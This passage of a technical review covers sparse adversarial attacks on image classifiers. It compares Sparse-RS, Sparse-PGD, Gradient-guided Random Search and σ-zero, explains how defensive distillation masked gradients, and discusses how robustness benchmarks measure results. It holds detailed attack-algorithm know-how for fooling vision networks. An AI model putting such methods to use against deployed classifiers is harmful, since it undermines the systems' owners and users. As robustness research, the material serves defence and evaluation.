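| Any wrong class | 50 | 10,000 | 97.6% | 737 | 94.6% | 1,176 |
| Any wrong class | 150 | 10,000 | 100% | 171 | 100% | 359 |
| Random target | 150 | 100,000 | 98.2% | 9,895 | 95.6% | 14,470 |

At 150 pixels, reaching a chosen class took 58 times as many queries as reaching any wrong class on VGG, and 40 times as many on ResNet. The success rates reflect little of this difference because the targeted attack had a larger query limit. After 20,000 queries, it had succeeded on about 90% of images on VGG and 80% on ResNet.

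White-box attacks did worse in the same targeted test. PGD-L0 reached the target on 62.8% of images on VGG and 67.8% on ResNet. A version of the JSMA reached it on 0.4% and 1.4%. That version ranks pixels by the gradient of the cross-entropy loss instead of the original saliency map, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the 2015 rule performs.

White-box attacks did better than random search under two other limits. When the limit was 150 colour values instead of 150 pixels, Sparse-RS reached the target on 90.8% and 80.0% of images, while a white-box attack called PDPGD reached it on 92.8% and 94.2%. When the changed pixels had to form a single 40 by 40 square, a white-box attack succeeded on 99.4% and 94.8%, while the best random search, which had 50,000 queries, succeeded on 72.7% and 55.6%. The attacker only has to choose the square's position and then find good colours, which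 suits gradients. Gradient attacks seem to do worst when the attacker must pick a scattered set of whole pixels.

### Counting any success

Because Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS do badly on different networks, *Sparse-PGD* combines them in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. The ensemble runs three untargeted attacks in order, for up to 10,000 iterations each: Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, Sparse-PGD with the projected gradient, and Sparse-RS. Once one attack breaks an image, the later ones skip it. The order saves time but does not affect the result, since an image counts as robust only if all three fail.

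The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that change at most 20 pixels. The last three networks were trained to resist other kinds of attack.

| Network | No attack | PGD-L0 | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained against L-infinity attacks | 84.6% | 21.4% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
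| Trained against L2 attacks | 89.8% | 17.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Trained against L1 attacks | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 16.9% |

A different attack performs best on each of these networks, and it comes within two percentage points of the ensemble. An evaluator using only Sparse-RS would have reported twice the ensemble's figure for the network trained against L2 attacks.

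The ensemble's measured compute depends on how one counts backward passes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so each run of Sparse-PGD takes three times as much compute as Sparse-RS, and the whole ensemble takes up to seven times as much. Cinà and colleagues count forward and backward passes equally, so they give Sparse-RS twice as many steps as the gradient attacks when comparing them.

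### Training networks against Sparse-PGD

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images and updates the network's weights using the altered images, so the attack has to be strong after very few steps. Sparse-RS is not strong after so few steps, and *Sparse-PGD* reports that training with 20 iterations of it gave only trivial robustness.

Croce and Hein had already trained networks with PGD-L0. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 10 pixels, this raised robust accuracy under CornerSearch from 2.2% to 46.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.4% to 82.3%. Networks trained this way have little robustness against the newer attacks.

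*Sparse-PGD* trains its own networks with 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD per batch. The sAT networks use standard adversarial training. The sTRADES networks use TRADES, a method that trains on the original images and adds a penalty when the outputs for the original and altered versions differ. The attack differs from the test version in three ways, and experiments with sTRADES at a test limit of 20 pixels show how much each one matters:

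- **A larger limit.** The training attack may change six times as many pixels as the test attack, so 120 instead of 20. Training with 20 pixels gave a robust accuracy of 34.0%, with 120 pixels 61.7%, and with 200 pixels 55.5%.
- **A random choice of gradient.** Each batch uses either the projected or the unprojected gradient. Using only one of them gave 41.5% or 39.4%.
- **Fewer redraws.** The attack redraws its scores after ten unchanged iterations instead of three, because frequent redraws waste too many of the 20 iterations. Keeping the limit of three gave 51.7%.

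The resulting CIFAR-10 networks, again at 20 pixels, compare as follows with networks trained on PGD-L0:

| Training | No attack | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-L0, standard | 77.5% | 9.9% | 21.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| PGD-L0, TRADES | 90.0% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
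| sTRADES | 89.8% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Both new networks are far more robust than the older ones, and sTRADES loses about four points of ordinary accuracy compared with the undefended network. The gains also appear on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, sTRADES has a robust accuracy of 50.2% with a limit of 10 pixels. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, sAT reaches 61.2% with a limit of 200 pixels, compared with 0% for an undefended network.

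In the last two rows of the table, the ensemble's result also comes almost entirely from Sparse-RS. These networks were trained against Sparse-PGD, which succeeds on few images. *Sparse-PGD* reports that Sparse-RS is still finding new adversarial examples when it reaches 10,000 queries, so the figures are upper limits. In a later test on 2,000 images, the ensemble left sTRADES at 61.3%, while Gradient-guided Random Search, an attack introduced in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, lowered it to 58.0%.

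The patch experiments in *Sparse-PGD* suggest that the true figures are much lower. In these tests, the attack could change only the pixels inside small squares:

| Network | Scattered pixels | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 61.7% (20 pixels) | 46.7% (two 3 × 3 patches) |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | 61.2% (200 pixels) | 10.0% (two 10 × 10 patches) |

Two 3 by 3 patches contain at most 18 pixels, and two 10 by 10 patches at most 200. The test with scattered pixels therefore allows all of these perturbations, and others as well. If the two columns describe the same networks, as their identical accuracies on unaltered images suggest, robust accuracy to scattered changes at these limits cannot exceed 46.7% and 10.0%, respectively.

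*Sparse-PGD* attributes the drop to a general weakness of adversarial training against types of perturbation absent from training. But the training limits of 120 and 1,200 pixels were easily large enough to allow patches of this size. A more likely explanation is that attacks that start from scattered pixels rarely arrive at a compact block, so neither the training nor the ensemble covered such blocks properly. An evaluator can fix this by adding patch attacks to the ensemble, since any success within k pixels counts.

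## When the gradient points to the wrong pixels

An attack that ranks pixels by their gradients assumes that the gradients at the current image show what a large change would do. This assumption fails when a network is so confident that its gradients round to zero, even though changing a few pixels would still change the label. It can also fail when the gradient is exact, because a gradient describes only small changes and a sparse attack often takes a pixel from black to white in one step.

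### A defence that seemed to stop the JSMA

In the month that the JSMA appeared online, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence called defensive distillation. It adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

For given logits, a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defence has four steps:

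1. Train a network at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives to each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues attacked 100 test images from each dataset towards all nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values per image. The JSMA's success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

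| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The last MNIST figure corresponds to four successes in 900 attempts. The defence had little effect on accuracy. At a temperature of 20, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

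Papernot and colleagues believed that distillation made the network's outputs vary more smoothly with its inputs. They argued that the derivative of the softmax contains the factor 1/T, so raising T shrinks every entry of the Jacobian if the logits stay the same. They expected the weights to preserve this low sensitivity after T returned to 1, but acknowledged that this step needed further analysis. They wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race", because they saw no clear way for an attacker to adapt to it.

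### How large logits flatten the softmax

The network learns to match its labels after the logits are divided by the temperature T, so a network trained at a temperature of 100 learns logits about 100 times as large as one trained at a temperature of 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the total absolute size of the logits on MNIST and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

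Suppose that distillation multiplies every logit of a two-class classifier by 100, and that turning any one of several pixels white lowers the source class's lead over the target by the same amount.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network, T back at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source's lead over the target | 4.5 | 450 |
| Fall in the lead per white pixel | 1 | 100 |
| Pixels needed to change the label | 5 | 5 |
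| Probability of the target | 0.011 | about 10⁻¹⁹⁵ |
| Slope of that probability in one pixel | 0.011 | about 10⁻¹⁹³ |

Both networks are equally easy to fool, since changing five pixels is enough in each case. But the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the last two entries for the distilled network become zero, and an attack that uses its probabilities cannot rank the pixels.

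The gradient measurements of Papernot and colleagues fit this explanation. The average gradient entry was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 with distillation at a temperature of 100. They took this as evidence of a smoother network, but a saturated softmax produces the same numbers.

### How the defence failed

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence with three changes to the JSMA. They divided the logits by T before applying the softmax, which restored the gradients to a usable size. They also ranked pixels by α − β instead of −α × β, and changed one pixel at a time instead of a pair.

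On a distilled MNIST network with a temperature of 100, this attack reached the chosen target on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary network, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack against the distilled one.

The division by T probably explains nearly all of the improvement. When the gradients are computed on probabilities, β equals −α, so α − β is 2α, and both formulas give the highest score to the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

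In their longer paper of the same year, Carlini and Wagner also attacked distilled networks with new methods that work on logits. These attacks succeeded on every image, and the L0 version needed only slightly more pixels than on ordinary networks. When they raised the temperature from 1 to 100, the JSMA's success rate again fell quickly, but the average length of their L2 attack's perturbations did not change (the correlation with temperature was −0.05). Higher temperatures therefore made the JSMA fail more often without moving adversarial examples further from the original images.

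An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner created adversarial examples on an ordinary network, requiring the target class's logit to exceed all others by a set margin, and then tested them on a distilled network. With a margin of 40, all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks, a margin of about 20 was enough.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. Dividing the logits by T does not repair that attack, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

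### Two versions of the JSMA

Carlini and Wagner say the two versions of the JSMA fail for different reasons. The version on softmax outputs, which Papernot's group used to test distillation, fails because its gradients round to zero. The version on logits avoids that problem, but it gives full weight even to classes with almost no probability. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, the attack rejects it. They argue that distillation magnifies this weakness by making the logits T times as large.

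Larger logits alone cannot have this effect. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every α and β by 100 and every score by 10,000, so the attack would choose the same pixels in the same order. If the logit version fails, the distilled network's classes must also respond to pixels in different proportions.

The logit version may not fail in general, since the ones Wiyatno and Xu tried fooled a distilled MNIST network on nearly every image. They set no limit on the number of changes and counted the easiest target for each image, so their test was more lenient than one with a fixed target and a cap of 112 pixels. Like Carlini and Wagner, they found that the softmax version fails.

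### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is an early example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are tiny or misleading even though adversarial examples exist. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant to address its weaknesses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how a defence can hide its gradients by using operations that have no correct derivative, adding randomness that changes the gradient from one run to the next, or causing the gradients to vanish or explode.

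Gradient masking interferes with robustness estimates as well as attacks. CLEVER, a score meant to estimate how large a perturbation must be to fool a network, relies on gradients. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) concludes that the score is therefore not a true lower limit on that size.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists signs that gradients are sound:

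- More iterations make an attack succeed more often.
- A larger limit on the perturbation does the same.
- An attack with full access beats one that transfers from a similar substitute network.

A network that breaks one of these rules may be affected by gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes masking as one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later fails. The defence it examines has a loss surface with so many small spikes that plain gradient descent is unlikely to succeed.

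Masking can also arise without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tests networks on voting data with two classes and finds that some become so confident that computer arithmetic rounds their probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, which makes their gradients zero, as with distillation. A modified loss that compares logits instead of probabilities solves the problem.

A sparse attack can avoid saturation just as simply, by using the margin or dividing the logits before the softmax. Neither helps when the gradient is exact but the change is too large for the gradient to predict its effect.

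### One pixel, one large step

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* puts a limit on the error of a gradient's prediction. Take a pixel with C colour values and change them by v. Let g be the slopes of the margin in those values, and Δm the true change in the margin. Then

|Δm − g·v| ≤ λC/2

where g·v is the predicted change and λ measures how quickly the slopes can change as the pixel's colour changes.

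An example with one greyscale pixel shows where the formula comes from. The pixel is black, the margin's slope in it is −0.4, and λ is 1. Turning the pixel white changes its value by 1, so the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.4. But the slope can rise by up to 1 during this change, from −0.4 to 0.6. If it rises steadily to 0.6, its average is 0.1, and the margin rises by 0.1. The prediction is off by 0.5, which equals λC/2 with C = 1.

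This error hardly matters for small changes because it shrinks with the square of the change. Brightening the same pixel by 0.03 gives a predicted fall of 0.012 and an error of at most 0.00045. Slopes that are too inaccurate for an attack on a few pixels can therefore be accurate enough for one that changes every pixel slightly. For a colour pixel, C is 3 and the possible error rises to 1.5λ.

The formula guarantees an improvement only if the predicted fall in the margin is larger than λC/2. It guarantees that one pixel is better than another only if the difference between their predicted falls is larger than the sum of their error limits. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not estimate λ for real networks, many of which have kinks where the slope jumps. The bound explains why predictions can fail but does not show how often they do.

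### Comparing predictions with true effects

The same paper therefore measures the errors directly on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. It starts a search on each image and pauses it before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, it runs the network to measure how much the margin changes when the attack alters one more pixel or restores one it has already altered, then compares these effects with the gradient's predictions.

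The table shows correlations before step 1,000. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none, and a negative value means the prediction tends to be reversed. The first two columns compare rankings, and the last compares the sizes of the effects.

| Networks | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to drop | Size of effect, adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 0.00 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
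| CIFAR-10, nine trained against L-infinity or L2 attacks | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | −0.24 | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| ImageNet, no defence | −0.17 | 0.43 | −0.21 |
| ImageNet, four trained against L-infinity attacks | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | −0.05 to 0.04 |

Gradients are poor guides to which pixels to add. On ImageNet and five of the CIFAR-10 networks, they are much better at ranking which pixels to drop, but on four other CIFAR-10 networks they are worse at it. The error bound does not explain why dropping is often more predictable, since restoring a pixel can be as large a change as altering it.

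The rankings reverse on sAT and sTRADES, the networks trained against Sparse-PGD. This fits the attack results on these networks, where the gradient-free Sparse-RS breaks far more images than Sparse-PGD. The networks have some robustness, but an evaluator who relied on gradients would greatly overstate it.

The pixels with the highest predicted gains can be especially misleading. On one ImageNet network, the top 0.1% of candidates were predicted to change the margin by −0.079 on average but actually changed it by +0.053, so adding them usually made the image harder to misclassify. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks, the top candidates helped, but by only 0.072 instead of the predicted 0.461. Choosing the highest score favours pixels whose slopes are steep at the current image but flatten or reverse farther from it.

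The drop ranking is also more reliable on the CIFAR-10 networks where Sparse-PGD beats Sparse-RS, the other older attack. The correlation is at least 0.36 on the five networks where Sparse-PGD wins and at most 0.25 on the seven where it loses.

### Why it helps to reject bad steps

Unlike Sparse-RS, Sparse-PGD moves to a new image at every step, whether or not the loss has improved. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simplified model to show how much this difference matters when the gradient is uninformative.

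Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, and the attack may change 20 of them. Fifty of the image's pixels are helpful, and changing any one of these lowers the margin by the same amount. The attack succeeds if at least 10 of the 20 pixels it changes are helpful.

If the gradient contains no information about which pixels are helpful, an attack that accepts every step is in effect testing blind choices of 20 pixels. Any particular 10 of them are all helpful with a probability of at most (50/1,024)¹⁰, or 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. There are 184,756 ways to pick 10 pixels from 20, so the chance of success is at most

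184,756 × 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

That is about one success in 7 × 10⁷ tries.

Now let the attack swap one random pixel at a time and keep only improvements. If its set already contains j helpful pixels, a swap helps when it drops an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one. The probability of this is

(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004

If the set starts with no helpful pixels, the first improvement takes about 20 swaps on average. The tenth takes about 45, because fewer helpful pixels remain outside the set and a swap is more likely to drop a helpful pixel already in it. All ten together take about 300.

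The second attack has no more information about which pixels to change than the first, but it never loses its progress. Real pixels differ in how much they help, so the model's exact numbers do not apply to them. The assumption that effects add up is more realistic, since the measured effect of a swap closely matched the sum of the effects of its two halves, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. Most gradients contain some information, so the model describes the worst case for an attack that accepts every step.

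### Gradient-guided Random Search

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) combines the two approaches. It uses gradients to propose swaps and the network's true output to accept or reject them. The attack starts with k random pixels in random colours, then repeats these steps:

1. For each unchanged pixel, predict how far the margin would fall if the pixel took its best extreme colour.
2. For each changed pixel, predict how much it is currently lowering the margin.
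3. Draw some pixels to add, favouring large predicted gains, and the same number to drop, favouring small contributions.
4. Give the new pixels their extreme colours and restore the dropped ones.
5. Run the network on the new image. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.

The attack stops when the label is wrong. As in Sparse-RS, early swaps replace many pixels and later ones only a few.

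For example, suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the margin's slopes with respect to them are −0.2, 0.5 and −0.3. Raising red and blue should lower the margin, as should reducing green, so the best extreme colour is (1, 0, 1). The predicted fall in the margin is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.49. Red contributes only 0.02 because it is already close to its maximum, a limit that the JSMA's score ignores.

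Five rules, each based on the measurements, govern the details.

**Accept with the loss.** Because predicted sizes are unreliable, only the true margin decides whether to keep a swap.

The attack follows its ranking of pixels to add only loosely. It scales the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and draws each pixel with a probability proportional to exp(score/T). With T = 4, a pixel whose score is one standard deviation higher than another's is 1.28 times as likely to be drawn, compared with 2.72 times with T = 1. Following the ranking loosely does little harm when the gradient is uninformative. If the scores follow a bell curve and improving swaps have average scores, the attack finds improvements at least 97% as often as it would by choosing pixels uniformly at random with T = 4, but only at least 61% as often with T = 1.

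Setting T to 1 makes the choice of pixels to drop follow their ranking more closely. On the four defended ImageNet networks, dropping a pixel chosen this way lost 35% to 37% less of the attack's progress than dropping a random one. With T = 4, the reduction was only 13% to 14%.

The attack uses the sign of the gradient to predict the best colour for each pixel, and does not adjust the colour after adding the pixel. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity or L2 attacks, the predicted colour was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. On ImageNet, it was the best in 15% to 23% of cases.

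The attack excludes every pixel it has proposed until it accepts a swap or runs short of candidates. Without this exclusion, it would keep proposing the same few pixels, because the gradient stays the same until the attack accepts a swap. On three ImageNet networks, the top 1% of pixels would receive 18% to 24% of the draws even with T = 4.

### Results against sparse-AutoAttack

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares GRS with sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of Sparse-RS and two versions of Sparse-PGD, in 18 main settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 steps. GRS is significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight settings, weaker in one, and not significantly different in the other nine.

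The table gives robust accuracy in seven of the settings, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD column shows the better of its two versions.

| Network | Pixel limit | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
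| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, no defence | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, XCiT trained against L-infinity attacks | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS also needs less compute. If a forward pass counts as one unit and a backward pass as two, GRS uses three units per step, compared with up to seven for the ensemble. In timed tests on CIFAR-10, GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as running all three ensemble members on every image. The actual ensemble skips images that an earlier member has already attacked successfully, so the gap is smaller on weak networks.

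GRS could probably use less computation. It computes a gradient for every proposed image but uses that gradient only if it accepts the swap. Because it rejects most swaps, computing the gradient after acceptance could reduce the computation to nearly one unit per step.

The two methods still break different images. On CIFAR-10, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed. An evaluator who wants the lowest robust accuracy should run both and count a success by either, which lowers the figure to 56.3% on sTRADES and 23.4% on the ImageNet XCiT network.

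### What each part contributes

Rejecting bad swaps has the largest effect. When GRS accepts every swap, robust accuracy rises by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points in five CIFAR-10 settings and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on the ImageNet networks.

The gradient matters less. In experiments with an earlier version of GRS, which performs equally well on CIFAR-10, choosing colours at random instead of by gradient raises robust accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels at random raises it by 0.5 to 1.3. Removing the gradient altogether raises it by 1.3 to 5.9 points. In the final version, allowing repeated proposals raises robust accuracy by 4.0 points on sTRADES and by 1.1 to 2.0 on three ImageNet networks, but has little effect elsewhere.

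GRS relies on rejection because its proposals are partly random, so these figures do not mean that Sparse-PGD would improve by 10 to 30 points if it rejected bad steps. Sparse-PGD has another way to preserve progress, because it carries its pixel scores from one step to the next. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks in the table above, Sparse-PGD accepts every step and leaves a robust accuracy of 9.4%, compared with 26.1% for GRS without rejection.

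### Where GRS loses, and a result without an explanation

GRS is significantly weaker than the ensemble in only one of the main settings, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 attacks, where GRS leaves 6.4% robust accuracy and the ensemble leaves 4.7%. More computing time does not close the gap, since the earlier version of GRS still leaves 5.6% with about the same budget as the ensemble. GRS is also weaker on the undefended ImageNet network with a limit of 100 pixels, where it leaves 0.9% and the ensemble 0.3%, and in one of three runs with a limit of 50. GRS needs gradients, so it cannot replace Sparse-RS when an attacker sees only the network's outputs.

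The results on sAT and sTRADES are harder to explain. On these networks the gradient ranks pixels the wrong way round, its choice of colour is no better than chance, and GRS-style proposals succeed no more often than those of Sparse-RS. GRS should therefore gain nothing from the gradient, and on sAT it performs about as well as Sparse-RS. On sTRADES, however, GRS is 3.4 points stronger. It breaks 101 images that Sparse-RS misses, and misses 33 that Sparse-RS breaks. Removing the gradient from the choice of pixels or colours makes GRS weaker on sTRADES.

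*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* leaves this question open. The measurements may miss the cases that matter, because they cover individual changes at two early points in a run of 10,000 steps and average over images on which the search had not yet succeeded. A gradient that misleads on most of those images could still help on a few, or help later in the run, and a search that rejects bad swaps would lose little on the rest.

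## How results on image benchmarks are measured and compared

Tests of GRS report robust accuracy at a fixed number of pixels, tests of σ-zero often report the median number of changed values, and tests of the JSMA report a success rate. These measures can rank two attacks in opposite orders, even on the same images.

### Two attacks on ten images

The table shows an invented example of two minimum-count attacks, A and B, on ten images. Each entry is the number of pixels the attack changed to cause an error. The network mislabels images 1 and 2 before any attack, so they need no changes.

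| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 22 | 30 | fails |
| Attack B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 15 | 40 |

The common measures give these results:

| Measure | A | B | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at 20 pixels, images 3 to 10 | 62.5% | 75% | B |
| Success rate at 20 pixels, all ten images | 70% | 80% | B |
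| Robust accuracy at 20 pixels | 30% | 20% | B |
| Robust accuracy at 5 pixels | 60% | 80% | A |
| Median count, images 3 to 10 | 11.5 | 10 | B |
| Median count, all ten images | 7.5 | 8 | A |
| Mean count over successes, images 3 to 10 | 12.4 | 15 | A |

A has the better mean because the mean leaves out image 10, where A failed. The median includes failures as infinitely large counts, but the comparison of medians depends on whether the two initial errors are included.

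Plotting robust accuracy against the pixel limit avoids having to choose a single limit. The curves for attacks A and B both start at 80%, the accuracy without an attack, and drop by ten points each time the limit becomes high enough for the attack to break another image. A's curve is lower up to 7 pixels, and B's is equal or lower from 8 pixels on. An evaluator with both attacks can also use whichever does better on each image. At 20 pixels, the two attacks together break seven images, which leaves a robust accuracy of 10%.

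All these measures count a barely altered pixel the same as one that goes from black to white. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, argue for measures that mostly ignore tiny changes. One of the two they use, the Hoyer measure, is

(√N − L1 length / L2 length) / (√N − 1)

for N entries. It is 1 if a single entry changed and 0 if all entries changed equally. For four pixels with changes of 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, L0 is 4, the maximum, while the Hoyer measure is 0.97. This suits attacks that leave small changes everywhere, but it cannot check whether an attacker stayed within a fixed number of pixels.

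### Images that were wrong before the attack

If a network has accuracy a without an attack, and the attack succeeds on a share s of the correctly labelled images, then

robust accuracy = a × (1 − s)

success rate with initial errors counted = 1 − a × (1 − s)

The second figure is higher than s whenever the network makes any errors and the attack fails on some images. Cinà and colleagues count initial errors as successes in their tests of σ-zero. One of their CIFAR-10 networks has an accuracy of 89.69%, so its initial error rate is 10.31%. The attack PDPGD, run for 100 steps on this network, also has a success rate of 10.31% at limits of both 24 and 50 colour values, so it did not fool the network on any image that the network had classified correctly.

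Initial errors can also make a median useless. On two of the ImageNet networks, the median is 0 for all five attacks, which means the networks mislabelled about half or more of the test images without any attack. The paper lists their accuracies as 55.6% and 64.0%, so the 1,000 test images must have been harder than usual or prepared differently.

FastJSMA's success rates seem to exclude images that the network misclassified before the attack. Gao and colleagues define the success rate as the share of all tested images that the network misclassifies after the attack, which, read literally, would include those errors. But changing random pixels succeeded on only 2.97% of ImageNet images. A ResNet18 in the σ-zero tests mislabels 23.5% of ImageNet images without an attack, so including such errors would have made the random-pixel rate far higher for a similar network.

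Gao and colleagues define the attack's goal as changing whatever label the network first gave, so an image that the network initially misclassified counts as a success if its label changes, even to the correct one. FastJSMA's 54.89% on ImageNet therefore cannot be converted into a robust accuracy.

### RobustBench and AttackBench

RobustBench is a public collection of trained networks that tracks progress in defending against L-infinity and L2 attacks. It tests them with AutoAttack, an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. Most of the defended networks in recent tests of sparse attacks come from this collection, so different research groups can attack the same weights.

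A network's RobustBench score does not show how well it withstands sparse attacks. Cinà and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 59.53% against L-infinity attacks. Its robust accuracy fell to 0.05% when the sparse attack σ-zero could change 100 of an image's 3,072 colour values.

AttackBench ranks attacks instead of networks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they take the smallest perturbation that any attack found, and combine these results into the curve of an imaginary best attack. Each real attack then gets an optimality score:

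(box − area under the attack's curve) / (box − area under the best curve)

Each area is measured from a limit of zero to the limit at which the best curve reaches zero. The area of the box is that second limit multiplied by the accuracy without an attack. A score of 1 means the attack matched the best result on every image. The overall score is the average over all the networks.

In the invented example, the best curve reaches zero at 40 pixels, so the area of the box is 0.8 × 40 = 32. The area is 12.7 under A's curve, 12.0 under B's and 9.5 under the best one. A therefore scores (32 − 12.7)/(32 − 9.5) = 0.86, and B scores (32 − 12.0)/(32 − 9.5) = 0.89.

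An attack's score depends on which other attacks are in the pool, so a new entry can change the order of those already ranked. Suppose a third attack breaks image 10 with 20 pixels and does worse than A and B on the other images. The best curve now reaches zero at 20 pixels, and the areas are measured only up to that point. A's score becomes 0.76 and B's 0.75, so the two swap places although neither has changed. A rank should therefore be read together with its date.

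AttackBench also found that different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and that the code of some attacks contained five programming errors in total. These findings make it more plausible that a faulty implementation caused SparseFool's strange results in the σ-zero tests, where it often altered every value in the image.

The σ-zero paper reports that σ-zero clearly beat all the other L0 attacks in AttackBench on nine further defended networks and came very close to the imaginary best attack. Three of the six people who developed σ-zero also worked on AttackBench. AttackBench covers gradient-based attacks, so its ranking does not show how σ-zero compares with a random search such as Sparse-RS.

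### Why σ-zero wins in one paper and loses in another

In the σ-zero paper, Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero beat PGD-L0, Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD in 17 of 18 configurations, each with a different network. That seems to conflict with the earlier result from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, where σ-zero failed to break 19% to 37% of images on nine defended CIFAR-10 networks, while sparse-AutoAttack failed to break 5% to 14%.

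The first claim is slightly too strong. It holds at a limit of 50 colour values on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at 100 and 150 on ImageNet, if ties count as wins. At 24 colour values, another attack was ahead on five of the twelve MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, by less than one percentage point in each case.

The best single member of sparse-AutoAttack left 6% to 15% on the same nine networks, still far below σ-zero's figures, so the use of an ensemble does not explain the second result either.

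The tests differ in several other ways:

| | σ-zero paper | *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on CIFAR-10 | 24, 50 or 100 colour values | 20 pixels on defended networks |
| Steps for gradient attacks | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Queries for Sparse-RS | 2,000 | 10,000 |
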